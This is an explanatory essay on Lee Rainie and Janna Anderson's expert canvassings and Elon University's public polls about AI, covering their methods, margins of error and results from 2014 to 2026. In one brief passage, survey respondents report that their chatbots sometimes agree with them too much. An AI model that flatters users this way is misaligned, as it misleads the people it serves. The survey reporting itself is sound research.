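# Lee Rainie's expert canvassings and public surveys on the future of AI

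## Who is Lee Rainie, and how does he ask experts and the public about AI?

Lee Rainie is an American researcher who has spent more than 25 years asking people how digital technology affects their lives and what they expect it to do next. He directs the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University in North Carolina. He came there in 2023 from Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organization in Washington, where he ran the internet and technology project for 24 years. His team at Pew produced more than 850 reports, by the Elon center's count. Before joining Pew, he was a journalist, and he was managing editor of the newsmagazine U.S. News & World Report from 1987 to 1999. In his work on AI, he polls the American public and, with Elon communications professor Janna Anderson, runs what they call canvassings, in which they invite a chosen list of experts to answer a few multiple-choice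 questions and then write an essay about the future.

Rainie recalls that he got the idea of asking experts where the internet was heading from a conversation with Elon faculty members about his new job at Pew (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2024). Elon set up a center called Imagining the Internet, with Anderson as director, and the partners first built a database of predictions that experts had made in the early 1990s. They ran their first canvassing in 2004. Pew funded the series at the start, and Rainie later co-led it. After he moved to Elon, the university renamed Anderson's center the Imagining the Digital Future Center and broadened its agenda. *A New Age of Enlightenment?* (Rainie and Anderson, 2024) was the center's first study under that name and the first to pair a canvassing with a national poll.

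There are more reports than canvassings because a single canvassing can cover several topics, and Rainie and Anderson have often published each topic separately. The 2012 canvassing led to eight reports and the 2016 canvassing to five, according to Elon University's *Future of Digital Life Canvassings*. By 2023, the partnership with Pew had run 16 canvassings and published 48 reports. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Being Human in 2035* (2025) came out of the 18th canvassing, but its method notes number it as the 51st report. The Center's method notes for 2026 mistakenly refer to a "52nd canvassing". The 2026 canvassing was the 19th, and 52 is the number of reports, according to the same study's executive summary (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026).

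### How a canvassing works

The 2026 canvassing was about resilience, meaning the capacity of people and institutions to adjust to AI's growing role without losing judgment, purpose or control. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements*, Rainie and Anderson describe how they ran it.

They began with a list of more than 4,000 people. About half were already in their files from earlier studies, including a few from the database of 1990s predictions. They added the other 2,000 in the second half of 2025. These included AI executives, researchers and critics; scholars of resilience from fields such as psychology, philosophy and law; government officials; graduate students; and people in civil society groups. Many had ties to bodies that set internet standards or debate internet policy, such as the Internet Engineering Task Force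 and the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum.

Everyone on the list received a link to an online questionnaire, which stayed open from December 26, 2025, to February 12, 2026. Rainie and Anderson encouraged recipients to share the link with others who might be interested.

Respondents first answered multiple-choice questions about when AI would play a significantly larger role in daily life, how much human activity it would then influence or control, how satisfied most people would be with that, and how resilient they would be. They also estimated what share of digitally connected people would master each of eight listed "dimensions" of resilience, such as emotional steadiness and moral courage. Rainie and Anderson published this last question but not the answers, explaining that the essays did not address the eight dimensions. They acknowledge that respondents might have had the list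 in mind as they wrote their essays.

Respondents then wrote an essay. Those who doubted that AI would play a much more significant role only had to explain why. Everyone else was asked which capacities we "must" cultivate, which actions we "must" take "right now", what new vulnerabilities might arise, and what coping strategies people should learn. These respondents were in effect asked for essays urging action on resilience, which is worth remembering when reading that most of the essayists urged it.

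Some respondents chose to stay anonymous. Rainie and Anderson invited them to describe their backgrounds, and readers see only that description, such as "an accomplished computer scientist at a major U.S. university."

In total, 386 people answered at least one question, and 249 wrote at least a sentence or two. More than 200 of those written responses dealt directly with the prompt, and many were long. Rainie and Anderson also asked the writers whether they had used a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Of the 197 who replied, 74% had not used one, 19% had used one "somewhat", and 7% said it had made a significant difference to their answer. Rainie and Anderson used LLMs too, to suggest broad themes in more than 300 pages of answers, help organize the essays, and check spelling and punctuation. They say they made all the choices about analysis and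 writing themselves and that the models made no substantial contribution.

The exact response rate can't be calculated from the 386 answers and 4,000 invitations, because some people may have forwarded the link to colleagues. The 386 may include answers from those colleagues, but the 4,000 doesn't count them among the people asked. If 60 answers came from forwarded links, for example, then 326 of the people invited directly replied, or about 8%. The rate among people who were forwarded the link would still be unknown, because nobody knows how many there were. Rainie and Anderson think this "snowball" effect was small if it happened at all. The figures show only that fewer than one in ten of the people they wrote to took part.

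The two previous canvassings followed the same steps with a shorter list.

| | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire open | Oct. 4–Nov. 6, 2023 | Dec. 27, 2024–Feb. 1, 2025 | Dec. 26, 2025–Feb. 12, 2026 |
| Invited directly | 2,000 | more than 2,000 | more than 4,000 |
| Answered at least one question | 328 | 301 | 386 |
| Answered a typical multiple-choice question | about 250 | 250–260 | 330–360 |
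| Wrote an answer | 166 | 191 | 249 |

Between 2025 and 2026 the list roughly doubled, but the number of respondents rose by only 28%. The older canvassings were much bigger, with more than 1,600 contributors in 2014 and 1,150 respondents over the winter of 2017–18. Rainie and Anderson also add new names each time to suit the topic, so the respondents change from one canvassing to the next. If a percentage changes between two canvassings, experts may have changed their minds, or different experts may have responded.

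### How a public survey works

In July 2025, the Imagining the Digital Future Center asked American adults the questions from that year's expert canvassing. The polling firm SSRS conducted the survey using its standing panel. The Center's *Methodology and topline findings* describes how SSRS recruits panel members from home addresses drawn at random from the U.S. Postal Service's file of all known addresses, and adds others by dialing random prepaid cell phone numbers. Pollsters call a panel recruited at random in this way a probability-based panel. Members who do not use the internet, or prefer not to answer online, can take surveys by telephone. Between July 17 and 20, 1,005 adults answered the survey, all but 30 of them online.

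Some kinds of people still answer more readily than others, so SSRS weights the data. Each respondent starts with a base weight that reflects their chance of being selected. SSRS then adjusts the weights until the sample matches the adult population on age, sex, education, race, region, party, religion, and how often people use the internet. If the sample has too few young men without a college degree, each of them counts for more.

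The margin of error says how far a result may stray from the truth purely because the pollster asked one random sample and not another. For a simple random sample in which everyone counts equally, the usual 95% margin for a result near 50% is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,005) ≈ 0.031,

or about 3.1 percentage points either way. The July 2025 poll has a margin of 3.5 points. The difference comes from the weighting. When some answers count for more than others, the result leans harder on fewer people, and chance has more room to push it around. Pollsters measure this loss with the "design effect", which SSRS (2026) calculates as

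n × Σw² / (Σw)²,

where n is the number of respondents and w is each one's weight. With equal weights it comes to exactly 1. If half the sample counted three times as much as the other half, it would be 1.25. The margin of error grows with its square root.

The July 2025 methodology doesn't include the design effect, but it can be estimated from the margin of error. Raising the margin from 3.1 to 3.5 points requires a design effect of about 1.3, which gives the 1,005 interviews roughly the precision of 780 unweighted ones. That is in line with other surveys on the same panel. For a July 2026 survey of 1,031 adults, SSRS reports a design effect of 1.23 and a margin of 3.4 points, which matches the formula. The formula also gives the published margin of 5.1 points for the January 2025 poll behind the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Close encounters of the AI kind* (2025), which had 500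 LLM users and a design effect of 1.37.

The poll's advantage over a canvassing is its random sample from a known population, which can be weighted to match census and survey figures. Rainie and Anderson could not weight a canvassing this way because there is no census of AI experts. But a smaller share of the people approached respond to the poll than to a canvassing. In the July 2026 survey, 53.5% of the invited panel members completed the questionnaire, but the cumulative response rate falls to 2.0% once SSRS counts people who never joined the panel. SSRS also warns that question wording, inaccurate answers and bias in who responds can add error beyond the margin of error.

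Not all of the Center's polls use a probability-based panel. The 2023 poll did, surveying 1,021 adults through the firm Ipsos with a margin of error of 3.2 points. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) reports a May 2026 survey on emotional and social uses of AI, for which YouGov interviewed 4,268 internet users from online panels. YouGov kept 4,031 whose mix of gender, age, race and education matched census data, and 1,000 of those used AI in the ways the survey was about. Rainie and his co-author Jason Husser, who directs the Elon University Poll, give a margin of 3.68 points. Unlike a margin based on random recruitment, this one depends on the assumption that panel members who match the population on the chosen traits also match it in their dealings with AI. The traits included education, home ownership and presidential vote but, unlike the SSRS weighting, not how often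 people go online, which is a real gap in a survey about chatbots.

Asking both groups the same questions lets Rainie compare experts with the public, which he could not do when he only canvassed experts. The July 2025 poll of the public came six months after the canvassing, and the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) cautions that AI moved quickly in between. The Center calls the two sets of questions identical, but the opening question asked experts about interactions with "AI and related technologies" and the public about interactions with "LLMs". Much of the rest matches word for word.

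### Who ends up in a canvassing

The main objection to the canvassings is that respondents select themselves from a list that is already skewed. Of those who named their field in 2023, 33% were professors or teachers, 17% research scientists and 14% futurists or consultants. Only 9% were technology developers or administrators, and 3% entrepreneurs or business leaders. Barry Chudakov, Tracey Follows, Jerome Glenn and Louis Rosenberg, who all work as futurists, consultants or technology executives, are repeat contributors, named in 2023, 2025 and 2026. People who think AI will turn out to be a fairly ordinary technology also have less reason to write an essay about how it will change humanity.

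The choice of topic can bias the list further. For a study of whether society needs to build resilience, Rainie and Anderson sought out scholars of resilience, who presumably think it matters. But the wider search brought in people from outside the usual internet-policy circle. The 2026 essayists include David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, and Nisan Stiennon, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff.

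Rainie and Anderson themselves label each of these recent studies a nonscientific canvassing of a non-random sample, meaning that the participants were not chosen by chance from a defined population, and they attach no margin of error. They are looking for the range of reasoning. The 2025 invitation suggested 500 to 1,000 words and asked for a "detailed illumination of the reasoning behind your expectations". An argument is no weaker because its author volunteered it, and a reader can learn from 191 essays what a well-informed person might worry about or hope for without knowing how many other experts agree.

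I think this reply succeeds for the essays and fails for the percentages.

People tend to repeat the percentages without the label. The Center's own announcement of the 2025 study began "A majority of global technology experts say", but that majority was 61% of the 250 or so people who answered the question.

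## What have the experts said about AI, and how have their forecasts fared?

Rainie and Anderson have been canvassing experts about AI since 2014. They started with jobs and moved on to ethics, control, and what AI might do to people's minds. They changed the question nearly every time, so each percentage makes sense only alongside the exact question the experts were asked.

### The canvassings of 2014 to 2023

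Pew Research Center's *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs* (2014) canvassed experts and some interested members of the public on whether AI applications and robots would "have displaced more jobs than they have created by 2025". Of the 1,896 who answered, 48% said yes and 52% said no. The optimists mostly argued from history. Vint Cerf, Google's chief internet evangelist, wrote that technology had always created more jobs than it destroyed, and that someone would have to make and service the new machines. The pessimists thought this wave of automation would be different because it would reach white-collar work. Tom Standage, digital editor of The Economist, noted that workers in earlier revolutions had more time to retrain. Many on both sides agreed that schools were not preparing students for the economy they would enter.

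*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humans* (Anderson, Rainie and Luchsinger, 2018) reported how 979 experts, canvassed in the summer of 2018, chose between two futures for 2030. In one, AI would "enhance human capacities and empower them", and most people would be better off most of the time. In the other, it would "lessen human autonomy and agency" so much that most people would not be better off. The hopeful option was chosen by 63% of the experts, and the other by 37%. Their hopes centered on health care and education, while their fears ranged from surveillance and job losses to autonomous weapons. Most of the experts had long-term worries, including many who chose the hopeful option.

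In *Experts Doubt Ethical AI Design Will Be Broadly Adopted as the Norm*, Rainie, Anderson and Vogels (2021) asked whether by 2030 most AI systems in use would employ "ethical principles focused primarily on the public good". Of 602 respondents, 68% said no and 32% said yes. The doubters said that people disagree about what ethical AI is, and that the companies and governments that control AI want profit and power. They also expected competition between the United States and China to push ethics aside. The optimists thought that a consensus was forming, partly modeled on medical ethics, and that markets and courts would drive out the worst systems.

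For *The Future of Human Agency*, Anderson and Rainie (2023) asked whether AI systems in 2035 would be designed so that people could "easily be in control of most tech-aided decision-making" relevant to their lives. Of 540 experts, 56% said they would not. Many of them argued that the owners of these systems gain little by giving users control, and that users prefer convenience. Paul Jones, an emeritus professor at the University of North Carolina, pointed out that people can override a search engine's default settings but almost never do. The 44% who said yes expected customers to demand control and regulators to require it. Marc Rotenberg, who founded the Center for AI and Digital Policy, predicted that within a decade the law would require systems with inadequate human oversight to be shut down.

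Those answers came in during the summer of 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The next canvassing opened four weeks after the release. In *As AI Spreads, Experts Predict the Best and Worst Changes*, Anderson and Rainie (2023) asked for the "best and most beneficial" and the "most harmful or menacing" changes in digital life likely by 2035. The 305 respondents hoped for new drugs, personalized medicine and better schooling. They feared disinformation, blanket surveillance, mass unemployment and a greater concentration of wealth, and some feared human extinction. Overall, 42% said they were equally excited and concerned, 37% were more concerned, and 18% were more excited. Anderson and Rainie reported that 79% were at least as concerned as excited, but 60% were also at least as excited as concerned, because the 42% in the middle count toward both totals.

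In the last canvassing of this period, in the fall of 2023, the Imagining the Digital Future Center asked 328 experts how life would have changed by 2040 and what was "most likely to be gained and lost". About 250 of them also rated AI's likely effect on 25 aspects of life. Of these, 79% expected more harm than good in privacy, 70% in wealth inequality, 67% in politics and elections, and 61% in warfare. Forty-eight percent thought it likely, and 47% unlikely, that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, might someday threaten humanity's existence.

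### Being Human in 2035

In the 2025 canvassing, Rainie and Anderson shifted their focus from society's institutions to people, asking 301 experts how a decade of living with AI would "change the essence of being human". According to topline results from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 50% expected roughly equal changes for better and worse, 23% expected changes mostly for the worse, 16% expected changes mostly for the better, and 6% expected little or no change.

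The 61% in the Center's announcement comes from a separate question about the size of the change. It combines the 38% who foresaw "deep and meaningful change" with the 23% who foresaw "fundamental, revolutionary change". Another 31% expected moderate change. These options don't distinguish good change from bad.

The experts also judged 12 human capacities one by one, comparing 2035 with the time before people had advanced AI tools.

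| Capacity | More negative | More positive | Equal | Little or no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep thinking about complex concepts | 50% | 21% | 21% | 7% |
| Social and emotional intelligence | 50% | 14% | 19% | 14% |
| Confidence in one's own abilities | 48% | 16% | 22% | 7% |
| Trust in shared values and norms | 48% | 10% | 24% | 11% |
| Mental well-being | 45% | 14% | 28% | 8% |
| Empathy and moral judgment | 45% | 12% | 25% | 12% |
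| Individual agency | 44% | 29% | 16% | 8% |
| Identity, meaning and purpose | 39% | 18% | 24% | 14% |
| Metacognition (thinking about one's thinking) | 36% | 27% | 20% | 14% |
| Curiosity and capacity to learn | 29% | 42% | 23% | 5% |
| Decision-making and problem-solving | 30% | 40% | 25% | 3% |
| Innovative thinking and creativity | 30% | 39% | 25% | 3% |

More experts expected harm than benefit on nine of the 12 capacities, and more expected benefit on the other three. The share expecting harm did not exceed half for any capacity. The gap was widest for trust in shared values, at 38 points, and narrowest for metacognition and creativity, at nine points each. Agency, a central theme in Rainie and Anderson's work, was one of the less lopsided results, with 29% of experts thinking AI would do more to strengthen people's ability to act independently than to weaken it.

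The experts tended to expect that people would get better at making decisions and solving problems but would think less deeply. Both could be true if people make good decisions with an AI tool but think shallowly without it. The question didn't specify whether to judge people with or without their tools, so respondents may have read it either way.

### The 2026 resilience canvassing

In 2026, Rainie and Anderson asked whether and how soon AI systems would "play a significantly larger role than they do today" in daily life and key systems. The Imagining the Digital Future Center reports that 82% of respondents expected this within 10 years and another 13% expected it in 10 to 20 years. The Center reports that 4% expected modest change or none by the mid-2040s.

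The experts also estimated how far AI would by then "influence, guide or control" people's daily activities and choices. Some 19% said it would in nearly all human activity and decisions and 37% said in most, which adds up to the 56% majority. Another 24% said about half. The phrase covers both a map app that influences which road a driver takes and a self-driving car that controls it. An expert who expected AI advice to be everywhere and one who expected AI to take over could therefore both have chosen "nearly all".

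Each expert also answered the second question for whichever period they had picked in the first, so the 56% isn't limited to the next ten years. If the same people answered both questions, between 38% (82 + 56 − 100) and 56% of them expected AI to play such a role in most or nearly all human activity within ten years.

The Imagining the Digital Future Center reported that most essayists called for a coordinated effort to help people and institutions cope with AI. Jerome Glenn, who heads the Millennium Project, a futures research group, wanted governments to start work immediately on international agreements to govern AGI. Arlindo Oliveira, a computer scientist in Lisbon, wanted reliable shared information to be treated as a public good. R. Ray Wang, a technology analyst, argued for a right to remain "purely human" because he expects people with built-in AI to compete with those without it.

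The proposals relevant to developers mostly concern how AI products affect their users. Evelyne Tauchnitz, an ethicist at the University of Lucerne, distinguished between helping people cope with AI and shaping AI so that people can act for themselves. She thought both were necessary but warned that too much coping can erode moral clarity. Alf Rehn, a professor of innovation at the University of Southern Denmark, recommended "deliberate friction", whereas software is usually meant to be effortless. His reason was that resilience includes knowing when to pause and think.

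Oliveira advised schools to "teach thinking itself", and Rehn advised them to teach AI literacy. Giles Crouch, a digital anthropologist, wanted "cognitive scaffolding", meaning support that lets people develop their own abilities while they use AI tools. Nirit Cohen, a consultant on the future of work, thought people would need help separating their self-esteem from the tasks they do. That is harder to put in a curriculum, and employers are as responsible for it as teachers.

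### Why the percentages are not a trend line

The 2018 and 2025 measures of expert optimism are not directly comparable because the questions offered different options. Anderson and colleagues' 2018 canvassing gave its 979 respondents two options, and 63% thought most people would be better off. In 2025, respondents had a middle option, which half of them chose, and only 16% thought AI would change people mostly for the better.

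If Rainie and Anderson had removed the middle option in 2025 and made everyone who chose it take a side, the positive share could have been anywhere from 16%, if all of them had chosen the negative side, to 66%, if all had chosen the positive. The 63% of 2018 falls inside that range. In 2025, 23% of the experts took the negative side and 16% the positive. The group may therefore have been gloomier than in 2018, but those who chose the middle option might have leaned positive.

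The questions also differed in subject, as the 2018 one was about whether people would be better off and the 2025 one was about the essence of being human. An expert who expected AI to cure diseases but make people worse at concentrating could answer the two in opposite directions without having changed their mind. The same applies to the apparent slump between 2018 and 2020, when only 32% expected ethical AI, because people can be better off using products whose makers care mainly about profit.

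Some respondents complained at the time about having only two answers to choose from. In Pew Research Center's 2014 canvassing, John Markoff, then a New York Times science writer, objected that he couldn't give the answer he believed in, which was "too hard to predict". In the canvassing on human agency, Anderson and Rainie found that the 44% who chose the hopeful option commonly expected people to have more control with some systems and less with others. Many of them would presumably have chosen a middle option if there had been one.

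The closest thing to a repeated question is whether experts feel more excited or more concerned. In early 2023, 42% were equally excited and concerned, 37% were more concerned, and 18% were more excited. That fall, when the Imagining the Digital Future Center asked how advances toward AGI made experts feel, the figures were 39%, 37% and 17%. The results were nearly the same, even though the second question was about AGI rather than digital change in general and some of the respondents were different. Two results less than a year apart can't establish a trend, but they are better evidence about the experts' mood than the drop from 63% to 16%.

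### How the older forecasts turned out

Most of the AI forecasts run to 2030 or later, so nobody can score them yet. But in *Predicting the Internet*, Vogels, Rainie and Anderson (2020) reviewed older forecasts about the internet. They picked eight topics from Rainie and Anderson's canvassings between 2005 and 2011 that had asked about life in 2020, compared the experts' answers with later events and research, and interviewed nine of the original respondents.

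| Topic | What most experts expected by 2020 | What the review found |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | The internet will have enhanced it (81%) | Research gave some support to both sides |
| Social tolerance | The internet will not have greatly advanced it (56%) | Experts warned of online polarization and hate groups |
| Tech firms | Norms will deter them from helping repressive governments (51%) | Neither this nor the opposite scenario came true |
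| Languages | English will not displace others online (57%) | "Somewhat accurate", though 61% of websites used English |
| Virtual and augmented reality | Widely used at work and at play (56% and 55%) | Neither had become mainstream |
| Work and home | Knowledge workers will have willingly merged them, and gained by it (56%) | "Indisputably true" |
| Mobile internet | Available to anyone, anywhere, very cheaply (56%) | 93% of people had coverage, but 3.6 billion were not online |
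| Institutions | Significantly more efficient and responsive (72%) | Change was slow, and most Americans doubted their officials' responsiveness |

Vogels and colleagues concluded that "many forecasts were on the mark". That conclusion is generous, because they set no rule for what counted as accurate and chose the eight topics themselves. They also interviewed mainly people whose predictions had turned out right. On virtual reality, for example, they interviewed Susan Mernit, a former Yahoo and America Online executive who had been one of the skeptics, but nobody from the majority who had been wrong.

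The majority was right about tolerance and partly right about languages and about work and home, judging by the wording of the scenarios. Vogels and colleagues called the work forecast indisputable because so many Americans had begun working from home during the COVID-19 pandemic. But the scenario described people who had "willingly eliminated" the boundary between work and home and were better off for it, and lockdowns are poor evidence that people did this willingly.

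The two largest majorities, 81% on intelligence and 72% on institutions, backed forecasts that had not clearly come true. In both cases the experts had expected the internet to improve people or organizations. They did better on tolerance and languages, where they rejected a dramatic scenario. Eight hand-picked topics can't show a general rule, but they are a reason not to treat a large majority, such as the 82% in 2026, as a sign that a forecast is reliable.

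The interviews are more useful than the verdicts because they show what a well-informed person had missed. Jamais Cascio of the Institute for the Future argued in 2009 that the internet was making people smarter. He later said he had "entirely missed" the internet's effect on emotion, because he and other forecasters had thought of it as a source of information rather than a place for people to interact. He added that many of them had been too optimistic. The experts in the recent AI canvassings pay far more attention to emotion, as the list of 12 capacities shows. They may have learned from the earlier mistake or be overcorrecting for it.

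### The 2014 jobs forecast

The 2014 question about jobs is the only AI question whose forecast date has passed. By the Bureau of Labor Statistics' count, American employers had roughly 20 million more payroll jobs in 2025 than in January 2014, when the canvassing closed. Unemployment had fallen from 6.6% to between 4% and 5%. Many in the pessimistic 48% had feared masses of unemployable people and a breakdown of the social order, but neither had happened in the United States by 2025.

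This suggests the 52% were right but doesn't prove it. The question was whether AI and robots would destroy more jobs than they created, and employment also grew because of population growth and the recovery from the 2008 financial crisis. A strict test would compare the number of jobs in 2025 with the number there would have been without AI and robots, which nobody can observe. In 2025 economists were also debating whether AI had begun to reduce young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to it. Any such losses could be too small to show up in total employment. If AI destroys jobs on a large scale after 2025, the pessimists will have been right about the danger but will have expected it too soon.

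The essays that Pew Research Center published alongside the vote show that some people on the winning side had poor reasons for their answer. One group expected few job losses because they thought the technology would advance slowly. Christopher Wilkinson, a retired European Union official, predicted that AI and robotics would remain "a niche" and leave the vast majority of people untouched for the foreseeable future, but by 2025 hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots. Cerf's prediction that searching Google would become "a dialog" was more accurate.

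Stowe Boyd, a technology analyst and one of the pessimists, expected machines to read X-rays by 2025 and call in a human only when they disagreed with each other. He also thought self-driving vehicles would immediately end truck and taxi driving as occupations. By 2025, driverless taxis were carrying passengers in several American cities, but the country still had millions of truck drivers.

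## What does the American public expect, and where does it differ from the experts?

Rainie was already polling Americans about AI at Pew, where he co-wrote reports on AI and human enhancement (2022) and AI in hiring (2023). At Elon, he and Anderson began with the October 2023 poll of 1,021 adults. In it, 29% thought AI would affect people's daily lives more for the worse, 17% more for the better and 31% equally both ways, while 23% didn't know. Looking ahead to 2040, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good to job opportunities, and 10% expected the reverse. People were more hopeful about health care, where 36% expected mostly good and 22% mostly harm.

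### What the recent polls found

In a poll on January 21–23, 2025, the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) asked adults whether they "ever use" an LLM, and 52% said yes. It then interviewed 500 users. About half (51%) said they mainly used LLMs for informal personal learning, and 24% mainly for work. Nearly two-thirds had held a spoken conversation with an LLM.

In the July 2025 poll of 1,005 adults, the Imagining the Digital Future Center asked how LLMs would change "the essence of being human" by 2035. Changes about equally for better and worse were expected by 41%, while 25% expected changes mostly for the worse, 9% mostly for the better, and 5% little or no change. The other 20% didn't know. About half (52%) thought the change in human capacities would be deep or revolutionary.

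*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a poll of 1,505 adults, including 1,163 LLM users, conducted May 14–18, 2026. In the poll, 69% said AI would weaken the bonds between people, including 33% who said it would weaken them a lot. Half were not confident that most people would use AI appropriately and effectively, while 15% were. Eighteen percent said AI already heavily influenced their daily routine, and another 45% expected it to within five years.

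Rainie and Anderson also found that 65% of adults had used an LLM in the past week, "up from 52% in early 2025". Use may have grown by more than 13 points, because the 52% includes people who use ChatGPT only twice a year, and the 65% probably leaves them out. In 2026, however, Pew found that only 49% of adults had ever used an AI chatbot, according to Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026). Some people may count the AI features in a search engine or office program as using Gemini or Copilot but not as using a chatbot. The pollsters' panels may also differ.

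*The Rise of AI Companions* is based on a separate YouGov survey from May 18–22, 2026. Rainie and Husser classified 27% of internet-using adults as "AI companion users", a broad category that includes anyone who had used an LLM to amuse themselves in the past six months, as 66% of the group had. Only 20% had turned to AI when lonely, and 9% had used it for romantic chat. The 31% who considered their AI a friend works out to 8% of internet-using adults. If they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% of companion users would miss it a lot and 36% wouldn't miss it at all. Of the group, 35% said their chatbot sometimes agreed with them too much, and a majority expected AI to increase social isolation.

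In the most recent poll, the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age*, published on October 13, 2026, 83% of adults expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates. 68% said most of the remaining jobs would pay too little for a decent lifestyle, and 62% said most would be dull and unfulfilling. Yet two-thirds of workers were comfortable using AI at work or would welcome it with more training, and half were highly confident that they could adapt their skills to their current job.

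Only 11% of workers were highly confident that government agencies would be helpful if AI significantly affected their jobs. In the earlier May poll, 39% of adults thought the companies making AI tools could be extremely or very effective at helping people adapt, compared with 34% for colleges, 27% for employers and 26% for schools.

### How experts and public compare on the 12 capacities

The table compares expert answers from the Imagining the Digital Future Center with the public's answers six months later. Each pair of figures shows the share expecting more negative change, then the share expecting more positive change. The last column shows how much further the public leaned negative than the experts, based on each group's negative share minus its positive share.

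| Capacity | Experts | Public | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making and problem-solving | 30–40% | 48–16% | 42 |
| Innovative thinking and creativity | 30–39% | 45–17% | 37 |
| Metacognition | 36–27% | 53–10% | 34 |
| Curiosity and capacity to learn | 29–42% | 38–24% | 27 |
| Individual agency | 44–29% | 49–11% | 23 |
| Identity, meaning and purpose | 39–18% | 42–9% | 12 |
| Deep thinking about complex concepts | 50–21% | 53–14% | 10 |
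| Social and emotional intelligence | 50–14% | 55–9% | 10 |
| Empathy and moral judgment | 45–12% | 49–8% | 8 |
| Mental well-being | 45–14% | 42–12% | −1 |
| Confidence in one's own abilities | 48–16% | 43–17% | −6 |
| Trust in shared values and norms | 48–10% | 41–9% | −6 |

The public leaned negative on all 12 capacities, including the three where the experts leaned positive. The groups were furthest apart on thinking skills that AI tools can assist, such as solving problems and coming up with ideas. They were closest on mental well-being, confidence and trust.

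*Experts' views on being human in 2035* (2025), from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, summarizes the hopeful experts' reasons, which mostly involve people working with AI. Some expected AI to take over minor decisions and leave people more attention for important ones. Others expected it to give people new sources of inspiration. Members of the public may have pictured someone trying to think without AI, since the question didn't specify whether the person was using it.

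The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) says that experts and the public were similarly concerned about AI's effect on people's ability to act independently. Similar shares, 44% of the experts and 49% of the public, expected AI to do more to weaken that ability than to strengthen it. But 29% of the experts expected AI to do more to strengthen it, compared with 11% of the public.

The public was also less sure than the experts. Between 10% and 15% of the public chose "I don't know" for each capacity, compared with 2% to 7% of the experts. This can't explain the largest gaps between the groups. If everyone who didn't know about decision-making had chosen the positive answer, the public would still have been 48% negative and 26% positive. But it does affect the smaller gaps. On trust, the experts appear seven points more negative than the public, but the difference is about three points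 among people who gave an opinion.

Comparing the public with the experts in the 2023 studies can be misleading, because Rainie and Anderson gave only the public a "not sure" option. On politics and elections, 67% of the experts and 51% of the public expected more harm than good, so the experts seem more worried. Excluding the 26% of the public who were unsure or refused to answer raises the public's figure to 69%. On job opportunities, the same adjustment widens the gap, with 68% of the public and 43% of the experts expecting more harm than good.

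In the July 2025 poll, adults with more education were more likely to expect harm from AI, which the Center notes is the opposite of the usual pattern for new technologies. Some of this difference could be because less educated adults chose "I don't know" more often.

### Why users report benefits but expect harm to others

In May 2026, 42% of LLM users told Rainie and Anderson that AI had improved their critical thinking, and 8% said AI had made it worse. Far more users also reported improvement than decline in their creativity, decision-making and motivation to learn. Yet 55% of adults were not confident that people would keep their ability to think critically and evaluate information, and only 15% were.

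Part of the explanation may be that the 42% describes users, while the 55% describes all adults, including people who avoid AI. The October work poll allows a partial test because it gives separate results for recent users. Among them, 30% expected AI to make it easier for workers to flourish and 30% expected it to make it harder, compared with 26% and 34% of all adults.

The Center compares recent users with all adults and concludes that familiarity "slightly softens pessimism". This comparison understates the difference between recent users and everyone else, because most adults are recent users. If 65% of adults had used an LLM in the past week, the share in May, then only about 19% of everyone else expected flourishing to become easier, and 41% expected it to become harder. Recent users were substantially more hopeful, though hopeful people may be more willing to use AI. Users were nearly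 as pessimistic as others about jobs, with 80% expecting a net loss, compared with an estimated 89% of everyone else.

People may also think they will cope with AI better than others will. *Americans predict AI's impact on society, them will be more negative* (2026) covers a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey that asked adults about AI's impact over 20 years on society and on them personally. Good Faith Media reports that 16% expected a positive impact on society and 40% a negative one. For themselves, 23% expected a positive impact and 31% a negative one. The same people answered both questions about the same period, so the difference isn't due to sample or timing. But it is modest, and more people expected AI to harm them than help them.

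That leaves timing as a third possibility. Users described what AI had done for them so far, while the question about other people was about the future. A user could reasonably find today's chatbots helpful and still worry about the effects of relying on them for ten years. To test this, the Center would need to ask users what they expect to happen to their own critical thinking.

Users may also be wrong about their own improvement, since nobody tested their thinking. In the same poll, 39% of users said they were becoming too dependent on LLMs for answers instead of thinking for themselves, and 51% said they felt lazy or took easy shortcuts at least some of the time. Without a breakdown of one answer by the other, we can't tell how many, if any, of the users who felt too dependent were also among the 42% who reported better critical thinking.

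The data indicate that users differ from non-users and that people's forecasts for themselves differ from their forecasts for society. They can't show how much of the gap comes from timing or from users overrating their progress. Some respondents may also have had a low opinion of other people's critical thinking to begin with, so their lack of confidence in others may have little to do with AI.

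### How the form of a question changes the answer

In the best-known result from the May 2026 poll, 64% of adults said AI will "undermine our sense of purpose and meaning in life", while 36% said it would help us "find greater purpose and meaning in life". Respondents could choose only between these two statements.

In the July 2025 poll, which offered more answer choices on identity, meaning and purpose, 42% expected mostly negative change, 9% expected mostly positive change, and nearly half took neither side. If opinions were stable over the ten months between the polls, forcing people to pick a side raised the share of pessimists by half, to 64%, and quadrupled the share of optimists, to 36%. The 64% would then overstate how many Americans had a settled fear about purpose. Among people with a firm view, pessimists would also outnumber optimists by more than the 64% to 36% split suggests.

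The two statements in the 2026 poll also differed in how much work AI would take over. In the gloomy one, AI would replace people in "most tasks", while in the hopeful one it would free them from "most routine tasks". Someone who expected AI to take over only routine work might have chosen the hopeful statement for that reason alone.

The October work poll let respondents say that AI would make flourishing easier and harder equally, and a third of recent LLM users did. With that option available, 34% of all adults expected flourishing to become harder, compared with the 64% who had chosen the gloomy statement about purpose. The two questions also had different subjects, since one was about workers' lives in five years and the other was about meaning in life generally. The Center could isolate the effect of the middle option by giving the same question to two random halves of its sample, with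 the option for one half and without it for the other. It already put some questions to half the sample in January 2025.

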